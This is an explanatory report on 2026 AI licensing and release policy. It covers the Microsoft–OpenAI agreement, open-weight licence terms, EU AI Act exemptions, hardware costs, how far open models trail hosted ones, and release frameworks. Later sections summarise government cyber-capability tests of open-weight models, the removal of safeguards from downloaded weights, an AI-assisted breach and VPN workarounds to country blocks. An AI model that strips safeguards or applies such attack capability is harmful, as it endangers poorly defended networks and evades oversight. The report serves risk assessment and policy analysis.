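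Microsoft has had the most important of these licences. It invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) dates the exclusive partnership to that year. Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology itself, and for years its cloud service, Azure, was the only public cloud to offer OpenAI's most capable models directly.

The two companies revised the agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised. Under the new terms, Microsoft would keep exclusive access to OpenAI's models and other intellectual property until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to *Microsoft And OpenAI Has Amended Their Long Term Agreement* (Ranasinghe, 2026). AGI usually means a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. OpenAI also committed to buying $250 billion of Azure services.

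The exclusivity soon conflicted with a deal between OpenAI and Amazon. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and AWS was to be the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for large companies. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* presents the next amendment as resolving this conflict.

OpenAI and Microsoft announced that amendment on 27 April 2026. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can grant similar rights to others. OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider, but they still launch first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot, and chooses not to, support the capabilities they need.

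Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage as before through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of its technological progress. The Next Web reports that the AGI clause is gone entirely, but the companies' joint announcement does not mention it.

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology lets it build its own products on OpenAI's models. A cloud company that only hosts or resells a model has narrower rights: it may offer a particular model or service to customers, on terms agreed with the developer. Some resellers do not run the model themselves, as with Claude on Microsoft's Foundry. Those that do, as on Amazon Bedrock, still cannot use the model's files however they like. Whether a right is exclusive is separate from how much it covers. Amazon had an exclusive right to distribute a single product, Frontier, while Microsoft's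 licence is now non-exclusive but covers OpenAI's models and products generally.

### If the developer withdraws a model

If OpenAI stopped offering a model in 2028 because it had found a dangerous flaw, Microsoft would be in the strongest position to keep using it. If Microsoft had a copy and its licence covered that model, it could argue that it was entitled to use the model until the end of 2032. The announced terms don't give OpenAI the power to recall a model, but the full contract may.

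AWS would probably have to stop selling the model once its permission to do so ended, perhaps after a notice period. AWS could still run the model if the files were on its servers, but doing so without permission would breach the contract and could expose AWS to a trade secret claim.

If OpenAI withdrew a model, an ordinary customer could keep using the answers it already had but could not ask for new ones. Any version it had tuned on OpenAI's servers would stop working. The customer might be entitled to notice or a refund, depending on its contract. It could move to Azure if Microsoft still offered the model there and Microsoft's licence allowed it to sell the model to others as well as use it in its own products.

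## Licences for models anyone can download

A developer cannot switch off a model that a customer runs on its own servers. The customer's right to keep using the model depends on the licence that came with the files. Everyone who downloads a given model gets the same terms, but licences vary between models, from short, almost unconditional permissions to long contracts with revenue limits and lists of banned uses. Copyright may not cover model weights, so some of these terms may be harder to enforce than they appear.

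### Permissive licences

The simplest licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, were written for ordinary software. They let anyone use, change, sell and pass on the material, provided that each copy passed on includes the licence text and keeps the copyright notices. Apache 2.0 also grants rights in the contributors' relevant patents. Neither licence restricts what the model is used for, so a start-up can build a product on it, a large rival of the developer can sell it as a cloud service, and an army can plan operations with it.

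Meta licensed Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, under Apache 2.0 in August 2026, according to *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) from Hugging Face, which runs the main website where developers publish models. OpenAI chose the same licence a year earlier for gpt-oss. An analyst quoted in TechTarget's *Belatedly, OpenAI releases two new open weight models* expected companies to be more comfortable with Apache 2.0 because it is well known. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* lists Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 under Apache 2.0, and Z.ai's GLM-5 under the MIT licence.

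### Conditions for large companies

In July 2025, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 under the MIT licence with one added paragraph. It required any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to "prominently display" the model's name, according to the company's licence file. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that Moonshot stopped calling its terms "modified MIT" when it released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Willison (2026) also credits the company with describing K3 as "open weight" and never as "open source".

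The K3 licence keeps the naming requirement and adds a condition for companies that sell access to language models. If such a company and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue in any 12 months, it "must enter into a separate agreement with Moonshot AI" before using K3 commercially. The limit applies to all their revenue, including revenue unrelated to Kimi.

A start-up with $50 million in yearly revenue that builds K3 into a coding tool needs no agreement, because the licence exempts products that only use the model inside particular features. It also doesn't have to display the name, since it earns only about $4 million a month. A cloud company of the same size that sells K3 through an API does need an agreement. Read literally, the clause also covers a cloud company that sells access only to other models but uses K3 in its own email service.

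In *Kimi's Tightrope*, Graham and Xu call the threshold "comically low" because nearly every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. They expect Moonshot to take a share of the revenue. The condition therefore gives Moonshot some say over who sells a model it has already published. It does not apply to internal use, so a laboratory or an army can run K3 on its own machines without asking Moonshot. The licence bans no field of use and only requires users to obey the law.

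### Meta's licences

Meta wrote its own "community" licences for its Llama models. Under the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, a company whose services had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release must ask Meta for a licence. Fortune (2023) described the same clause in the Llama 2 terms as a way to lock out rivals. Meta counts users only once, so a start-up that reaches a billion users later needs no further permission, but Moonshot's revenue test can apply to a company at any time.

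Llama 2's licence also barred people from using the model or its outputs "to improve any other large language model". Meta dropped that ban with Llama 3.1 in 2024, but required anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's outputs to start that model's name with "Llama". Products that contain a Llama model must display "Built with Llama".

The licence incorporates Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which bans impersonation, fake reviews and presenting the model's output as human work, among other things. It also bans military use, though Meta made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors in November 2024. The policy gives people who live in the European Union, and companies based there, no rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. All the Llama 4 models Meta has published are multimodal, so a French start-up has no licence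 to build on any of them.

In October 2026 Meta published a much stronger model under new terms. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions only "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use it for free. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) that products must display "Built with Muse", users must accept a usage policy, and companies that earn more than $20 million a month need a separate licence. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* instead puts the limit at $20 million over 12 months, and applies it to companies that sell access to the model or its derivatives. A cloud company that sells access to the model and has $50 million in yearly revenue would need Meta's permission under Financial Express' account but not under Lambert's.

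Financial Express reports that developers may train smaller models on Muse's outputs, a practice called distillation, but Lambert points out that the licence's conditions extend to outputs and derivatives, which leaves the legal position of such training unclear. He expects many companies to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. He adds that almost nobody has complied with the naming requirements that Meta and Moonshot imposed earlier.

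Meta sets stricter terms for its more capable models. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Glimmer has a permissive licence and Muse Spark Open a restrictive one, and that Meta is keeping its most advanced system, Muse Wonder, proprietary.

### Banned uses and research-only terms

Responsible AI licences, or RAILs, let people use and sell a model but ban particular uses. For example, BigScience's licence for BLOOM forbids using the model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Anyone who passes the model on must impose the same bans on the next user.

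These licences vary in which uses they ban. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025), McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues describe a website they built that lets people create a licence by adding optional bans to a fixed set of ten. People made just over 300 licences with it in 14 months. Many chose the bans on deception and disinformation, but few chose those on warfare or on injury and death. An army therefore has to check the licence of each model it wants to use. BLOOM's has no general ban on military use, whereas DeepSeek's earlier licence banned it entirely.

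Several leading developers have since given up such bans. DeepSeek now uses MIT-style terms, and Google replaced Gemma's custom terms with Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4. Over the same period, Moonshot and Meta adopted revenue limits. Among strong models, conditions that protect the developer's income seem to be becoming more common and conditions meant to prevent harm less common, although Muse Spark Open has both.

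Research-only licences are the narrowest. Meta released the first Llama on these terms in February 2023 and allowed commercial use five months later, according to SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide*. The Canadian company Cohere has used a similar non-commercial licence with an added list of acceptable uses, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Under either kind, a start-up can test a model but needs another licence before selling anything built on it. Non-commercial terms are looser for public bodies such as armies, whose own use may not be commercial even when it isn't research.

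| Licence | Start-up | Large rival | Army | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT or Apache 2.0 (GLM-5, Muse Glimmer) | Any use | Any use | Any use | Any use |
| Kimi K3 License | Free in its own products; must display the name if they grow very large | Needs an agreement if it sells access to models | Free for internal use | Free |
| Llama 4 Community License | Free outside the EU, with "Built with Llama" | Must ask Meta if it had over 700 million users at release | Banned unless Meta exempts it | Free outside the EU, within the usage policy |
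| Responsible AI licence (BLOOM) | Free apart from banned uses | Same as a start-up | Depends on the list of bans | Free apart from banned uses |
| Research-only (first Llama) | Tests only | Research only | No operational use | Free for research |

### Which models are open source

Most of these licences don't meet the Open Source Initiative's October 2024 definition of open-source AI, which requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose. Research-only terms, Llama's user threshold, Kimi's revenue limit and BLOOM's bans on certain uses all restrict that freedom, though some would affect very few people.

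Besides a permissive licence, the definition requires the code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. AI Central notes that gpt-oss, Qwen, Gemma and GLM-5 come without the data and methods used to produce them. OLMo, from the American research institute Ai2, meets both the licence and disclosure requirements. Ai2 publishes the model's data, code and evaluation methods along with its weights.

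The argument over the definition was mainly about data. Some free-software advocates wanted it to require the training data itself. Without the data, they argued, nobody can find the documents behind a model's bias or remove them and retrain the model, so the freedoms to study and modify the system are incomplete. The Initiative decided to accept a detailed description where developers cannot share the data, as with medical records or books whose copyright belongs to someone else. McDuff and colleagues give personal information as another example.

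For anyone who wants to audit a model, a description of the training data is a poor substitute for the data itself, as critics say. But a stricter rule would have excluded systems whose developers disclose everything they legally can, and most developers of leading models fall far short of even the looser one. For example, Meta's (2026) public summary of the data behind Muse Spark, a closed model related to Muse Spark Open, describes one part only as data from "a range of publicly available datasets", which is too vague for anyone to rebuild the model.

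Governments and software groups have started to move away from classing models as either open or closed. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* reports that G7 ministers rejected that two-way split in June 2026. Under their framework, claiming an Apache 2.0 label while keeping weights, data or training code private is "open washing". A few days earlier, the Linux Foundation had released OpenMDW 1.1, a licence designed for models rather than software. Foster argues that degrees of openness also matter economically, because even partly open models can cut costs and help other companies learn the technology. A start-up that only wants to run and tune a model, for example, may lose little if the data stays secret.

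### How common each kind is

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. They classed 61.4% as permissively licensed, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. Usage policies applied to 21.2%, and 15% had no explicit licence. The count treats a small, old model the same as a new one near the frontier, so it reflects what people download more than what the strongest models' licences allow.

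In May 2025, McDuff and colleagues looked at a much larger group of about 1.7 million models on the same site. Fewer than 650,000 had a licence. Of those, it seems, 61.5% used open-source software licences and 12.1% had bans on particular uses. The paper describes adoption of such bans as growing, but it cites earlier work that found a share of over 20% around the end of 2023. Unless the two studies counted differently, the share has fallen while the number of models has grown.

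Nobody knows how often users obey the bans. McDuff and colleagues found good tools for counting licences but almost none for checking what people do with the models. Software can detect a restricted model in a company's code, but not whether the company uses it to write fake reviews. The paper suggests public complaint systems, "fingerprints" that identify a model, and watermarks in its output. These might help trace a model, but someone would still have to notice the misuse and connect it to a particular user.

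Bans in a separate document may also fail to bind users. Alibaba publishes most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and has a separate usage policy, but neither the licences nor the models' descriptions mention that policy. Chae and colleagues argue that the licence is likely to prevail because it grants broad rights without requiring users to accept anything else. A start-up that downloaded Qwen and never saw the policy could reasonably say it had agreed only to Apache 2.0. Meta avoids this problem by making its policy part of the Llama licence.

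### From a base model to an application

Many downloadable models are altered versions of other models, and the developer of an altered version can license only its own contribution. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek trained Meta's Llama 3.3 on answers from its own model R1 and published the result as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Chae and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's distilled models carry both the MIT licence and the terms of the base model.

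A start-up that builds a legal-advice chatbot on this DeepSeek model, which is based on Meta's Llama, has to follow both companies' terms. The MIT licence only requires it to keep DeepSeek's notice. Meta's terms also require it to display "Built with Llama", follow the usage policy and, if it gives customers a copy of the model, include Meta's licence and attribution notice. A start-up that reads only the MIT label would miss these requirements. The MIT licence also allows it to sell the chatbot to an army, but Meta's policy forbids this unless the army is exempt.

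DeepSeek itself does not seem to have followed Meta's terms exactly. The model's name contains "Llama" but does not begin with it.

Meta's conditions apply at each step in principle, but in practice they reach the start-up only if DeepSeek passes them on and the start-up reads them. If the start-up saw only the MIT label, Meta would have trouble proving that the start-up had agreed to anything more.

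The conditions in permissive licences are much easier to meet, but developers often fail to meet them too. Jewitt and colleagues traced 124,278 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 28,724 of them, all three were labelled with a permissive licence (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD). The researchers searched the files for the full licence text and a copyright notice. Only 3.2% of the 4,077 models in these chains had both, compared with 74.2% of the 16,408 applications. Even among models that had both, only 5.75% of links to applications preserved the notice.

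One of the models without a licence text is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model for comparing the meaning of sentences. It is labelled Apache 2.0, and 907 of the applications in the study use it. Their developers have no licence text in the model's files to pass on.

Jewitt and colleagues warn that such gaps may leave users unprotected by the licence and open to a copyright claim. That risk is probably small when the developer who chose the label also left out the text, since it would have to sue people for relying on its own label. The risk is larger when someone else's material is involved. The audit covers only models whose developers named their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, and the search could miss licence files in unusual places. But neither problem seems large enough to explain the gap between 3% and 74%. The researchers suggest that the websites are partly responsible,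 because GitHub, where developers publish most applications, encourages a separate licence file, while Hugging Face asks for a label.

Conflicts between licences are a more serious problem than missing text. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) examines how licences change between models and their descendants in a collection of 317,133 models. Of the patterns that could be traced, 34.8% were incompatible, rising to 36.8% after machine learning was used to fill in missing licences. Most often, a model with non-commercial terms had a descendant that allowed commercial use. A company that relies on the descendant's label could therefore be selling something the original developer released only for non-commercial use.

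### The exemption in the EU AI Act

In the European Union, the choice of licence also affects a developer's legal duties. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 removes the first two duties for free and open-source models. A developer outside the EU that releases such a model also doesn't have to appoint a representative there. All developers must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary, so they can't keep their training data entirely secret.

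To qualify in Europe, a model must have a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and its developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. Unlike the Open Source Initiative's definition, the European rules do not require training code or enough information to rebuild the model. A model such as Muse Glimmer can therefore qualify even if the Initiative would not call it open source.

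The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 deny the open-source exemption to models whose licences allow only research or non-commercial use, set user thresholds or require a separate commercial licence for certain uses. Llama 4 and Kimi K3 do not qualify for these reasons, and Muse Spark Open probably does not either, whichever account of its revenue limit is correct. It is less clear whether models under responsible AI licences qualify, because the guidelines allow some narrow, proportionate restrictions on safety grounds. A developer can also lose the exemption by charging for the model.

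No licence preserves the exemption for a model that poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though a developer can contest the presumption. A common estimate of training compute is six calculations per active weight for each token, or fragment of text. Meta says that Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active at a time. By this estimate it would cross the line after about 40 trillion tokens:

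6 × 42 billion × 40 trillion ≈ 10²⁵

If Meta had chosen the MIT licence for Muse Spark Open, the licence would no longer have ruled out the exemption, but Meta would still have lost it by training the model on more text than that. Meta would then also have had to test the model for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, although the last duty makes little sense for weights that anyone can download.

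## What changes when weights are published

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can still publish the weights later, but it can't take them back once they are published, because it has no way to find and delete the copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls this asymmetry one of the defining features of open-weight release. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes some of the strongest open-weight models, wrote the framework together.

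### What the developer gives up and what others gain

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor users, cut them off or shut the model down. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that it can't investigate abuse either. The developer also can't make anyone label the model's output. A hosted service can add a watermark or tag to each picture or text, but people who run the model themselves can leave it out.

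Flaws also become harder to fix, because a corrected version reaches only the people who install it, whereas an update to a hosted model reaches every user at once. People have built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen alone, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), so a flaw in a popular base model can persist in many products after its developer has corrected it. People who hold the weights can also remove a model's safeguards, and sometimes weaken them by accident while adapting the model for an ordinary purpose.

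In return, other people can do things that a hosted model doesn't allow. A hospital can run the model in its own building without sending patient records to the developer. Researchers in Lausanne built an open medical model with the Red Cross and tuned it to the organisation's humanitarian guidelines (Tech.eu, *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure*, 2026). Scientists who study how a model arrives at its answers often need the weights, which an API does not provide.

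Users also gain independence from the supplier. The US export order that interrupted access to Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 applied only to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, as @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026) reports. A company running an open-weight model on its own machines would not have lost access. A company that rents servers still depends on a cloud provider, but it can switch providers and keep the same model.

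### The cost of running a large model

A free download is not free use. To answer requests at a reasonable speed, a server has to hold all the model's weights in fast memory, and the amount follows from a simple multiplication:

memory = number of weights × bytes per weight

Developers commonly use two bytes per weight. Rounding each weight to one byte or half a byte saves memory but usually makes the model slightly less accurate.

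| Model | Weights | At 2 bytes | At 1 byte | At half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 1.6 TB | 816 GB | 408 GB |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |

Kimi's 1.56-terabyte download averages about 0.56 bytes per weight, so Moonshot evidently already publishes most of the weights at half a byte each. Large models of this kind use only a fraction of their weights for each token. This reduces the computation needed but not the memory, because the next token may use different weights.

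Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight of them has about 2.3 terabytes, enough for Kimi's weights and the conversations in progress. The weights alone would fill 20 of the older H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each.

An eight-chip B300 server costs very roughly half a million dollars to buy, before electricity and staff. Rental prices vary a lot between providers and from month to month. At an illustrative $5 to $8 per chip per hour, renting the server would cost $40 to $64 an hour, or about $350,000 to $560,000 for a year of continuous use.

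A large company, a government agency or a well-funded university can pay that. A small business could rent the server for an afternoon but would waste money keeping it running for a few employees. Moonshot's own service charges $10 per million output tokens and $2 per million input tokens, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). A day's rental at the lower rate costs $960, which would buy 96 million output tokens from Moonshot. A company that needs far fewer tokens a day saves money by sending its requests to Moonshot or another host, though it gives up the privacy that may have attracted it to open weights.

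Heavy users can save money by running open models on their own systems. The payments company Stripe handles 50 million requests a day this way, and @IT reports that this cut its inference costs by 73%. Stripe now needs only a third as many chips, so some of the saving probably came from better software rather than from avoiding a supplier.

Hardware is only part of the difficulty. In a developer survey by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and the research firm SlashData, 51% of teams using open models had put them into production, compared with 63% for closed models. The gap was wider among large companies, at 57% to 73%, even though they can best afford servers. Mozilla attributes the gap to tools and trust rather than the models' abilities. Ability may matter more than Mozilla suggests, because "insufficient performance" was the complaint that most distinguished developers who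 had given up on open models from those who still used them, although "performance" could refer to speed.

Models with under a billion weights account for 83% of Hugging Face downloads where the size is known, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). At half a byte per weight, Muse Glimmer fits on the graphics card of a good gaming computer. According to an August 2025 estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models of this size match the frontier's performance within a year or less. So a household can own a capable model, but it will usually be up to a year behind the frontier.

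### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

In late 2026, the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best hosted ones on general tests, and probably six months or more behind on some harder tasks. Researchers measure the lag by counting the days between when a hosted model first reached a given score and when an open-weight model matched it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in days, using the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out in the meantime. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Earlier releases show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind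 when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

The research institute Epoch AI applies the same idea to its own index, which combines many benchmarks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), both government testing bodies, have also published estimates.

| Source and date (2026) | Open-weight model | Kind of test | Lag |
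|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May | The best on each day | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, on a June release | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

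Some of the disagreement about the lag comes from how researchers decide that an open-weight model has caught up. Epoch AI counts it as caught up unless the hosted model is better by a statistically clear margin. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to score strictly higher, the same data gave a lag of six months instead of four.

The choice of benchmark matters as much. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, and Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do this more aggressively. It therefore thinks its own estimate of the lag may be too low. The lag is also longer on harder tasks. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short cybersecurity tasks and seven on long simulated attacks.

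Estimates of how far a model lags can differ between tests. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, about eight months behind across its suite. The Decoder reports that on UK AISI's short cybersecurity tasks, the model matched a Claude model from November 2025, a lag of five months.

Gaps in points are harder to interpret than gaps in time. On 1 September, Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. By November the gap was 18 points, 47 to 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Between those dates, Artificial Analysis had changed the tests and Anthropic had released a stronger model. Raschka used the Progress Index because it keeps a common scale.

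The difference seems smaller in users' votes than in test scores. On the Arena site, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 1,482 points in late November and the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1,527. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 45-point gap means that people would prefer Gemini's answer about 56% of the time. But votes on single answers are weak evidence of how well models do work that takes hours, where hosted models keep more of their lead.

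All these estimates exclude unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic both have stronger models internally, so the gap between the best open-weight model and the best existing model is larger than any figure in the table.

### Who publishes the strongest weights

Chinese developers have a clear lead in publishing open-weight models. Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have published most of the leading ones of 2026. American companies often start from Chinese models. 华尔街见闻 reports that most of the US open models with over 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of the year were adapted or converted from Chinese ones. Mistral, the main European contender, is further behind.

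A shortage of computing power gives Chinese companies one reason to publish their models' weights. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its capacity. Krywko (2026) argues in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets Moonshot spread the model through other companies' data centres. Moonshot loses some sales this way, but it didn't have the servers to supply those customers itself.

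Trust is another reason. At least eight jurisdictions have restricted Chinese hosted services, and @IT notes that companies there have kept using the weights on their own machines. A bank that will not send its documents to a server in Beijing may accept a Chinese model in its own data centre. The Chinese state also encourages companies to publish weights, through the support for open source in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 and its five-year plan of March 2026. These motives are hard to separate, and the commercial ones might be enough without state support.

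Among American companies, OpenAI and Meta have moved towards open weights since 2025, though not with their best models, and Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026. Alibaba has moved away from open weights with Qwen4-Max Preview, but other Chinese companies have little reason to follow, because China's draft export rules would treat open-source technology leniently.

The lag may not stay short. Tom's Hardware cites estimates that it could grow to nine months as the United States closes loopholes through which Chinese companies rented chips abroad, and as American developers make distillation harder. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it lacked chips. Amazon and Meta are not short of chips, so the strongest open-weight model could again be American if either published its best model.

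### The marginal-risk test

A published model can help someone do harm, but so can a search engine, a textbook or an older model. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what existing tools allow. To assess this, they name a specific threat, describe the existing risk and defences, look for evidence of what open models add, ask how easily society could defend against the added risk, and state their assumptions. Without such a comparison, a government might restrict a model for giving out information that anyone can find in a library.

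Kimi K3 is a good example because outsiders tested it before Moonshot published the weights. The threat is that someone could use it to break into computer networks. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) compared it with GLM-5.2, which was the most capable open-weight model for such work in June, and with the strongest US hosted models.

On ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious result, full control over what the target computer runs, while the strongest hosted models did so in 20 of 41 cases on average. The testers also gave the models a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack. K3 got through 17 of the 32 steps on average and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, and the hosted models averaged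 28.5.

The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so these results overstate what K3 could do to a well-protected company. The network was closer to that of a small business with weak security. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

K3 gave attackers moderately more ability than GLM-5.2, but it seems to have given them no more than the hosted models did. However, the testers had switched off the hosted models' safeguards, which an ordinary attacker could not do, so GLM-5.2 is the fairer comparison for most attackers. By that standard, the release added some risk in July, mainly to poorly defended networks, though probably not a new kind of danger.

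The baseline has since moved. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Anyone who assessed K3 then would have found that it added less than it did in July, because a more capable model could already be downloaded. This is a weakness in the test, because each developer can show that its model adds only a little to the last release, while the total grows to a level that nobody would have approved in one step. Zhang makes the related complaint that people need to agree on a baseline before they can compare results, and often don't.

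Defenders can use the same models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when an OpenAI system breached it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that tools that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies that criminals can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both could be right, because a technology company with security engineers may gain from open weights, while a hospital with old software and nobody to run the defence faces better-equipped attackers.

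### Proposals for deciding on release

The main proposals of 2026 accept that open weights have large benefits, but differ over which weights should be published and who should decide. Toh and Jain would have independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, decide instead of developers. These bodies would assign each AI system to one of three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work. The tier would depend on the system's highest rating for capability, autonomy, the stakes of its field, or its purpose and safety record. Weights could be public in the lowest tier but not in the highest.

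This rule is clear, but it would be hard to enforce. A safety institute in London has no power over a developer in Beijing, and once the weights are on the internet, it hardly matters which country they came from. Toh and Jain hope for an international body that would set tiers the way the Internet Engineering Task Force sets technical standards. Companies follow those standards voluntarily because their products would not work together otherwise, but a company that wants to publish a frontier model has no such reason to follow the tiers.

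Tse and colleagues leave the decision to the developer and ask for a wider margin of safety. Safeguards and access limits reduce some of the risk from a hosted model, so developers should start taking extra caution at a lower level of capability when a model is open-weight. To set that level, a developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society could cope. The framework has "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" that give early warning.

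It matters that a leading open-weight developer helped write the framework, but the framework relies on Z.ai and its competitors to restrain themselves. CAISI found that the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. The framework came out later, in November, so Z.ai's next major release will be a better test of it. The framework also leaves out the risk of people losing control of an AI system, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk. That is a strange omission in a document about irreversibility, since a developer could shut down a hosted model that was behaving dangerously but not every downloaded copy.

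Zhang's proposal would improve the tests rather than set a limit. Developers would specify in advance the skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time of the attackers they have in mind, which would make results easier to compare. Tse and colleagues, for example, expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and altering them takes so much hardware. They are probably right about altering the models, but the rental estimates above suggest that money is a weak barrier to running one and that skill matters more.

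OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before it released gpt-oss. Zhang reports that the model came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best hosted model on one test of practical biology knowledge, and that open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. OpenAI released the model after concluding that doing so could add some new biological risk.

Tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe, according to the AI researcher David Krueger, whom Zhang quotes. This objection applies to every proposal that depends on testing. A developer can correct a mistaken judgement later if it hosts the model, but not once it has published the weights. Toh and Jain add that a test of the original model reveals little about the altered versions that others will make.

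A developer can reduce this problem by first offering a model as a hosted service, so that outsiders can test it while the developer can still decide not to publish the weights. UK AISI and CAISI published their first results on Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after its launch and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights.

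## How a hosted model decides whom to serve

While a model stays on its developer's servers, the developer can refuse anyone at several points between when they open an account and when they receive an answer. Most of these refusals are automated and usually rely on little information, such as an internet address, a payment card, or a few pages of text. As a result, some honest people lose access and some people the developer wants to exclude get in.

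### Country and ownership

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a list of countries where they offer their models, and mainland China is on none of them. The simplest way to check a user's location is to look up the country of their internet address. A virtual private network gets around this check by passing traffic through another country. CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities* reports that some people in China reach ChatGPT and Claude this way.

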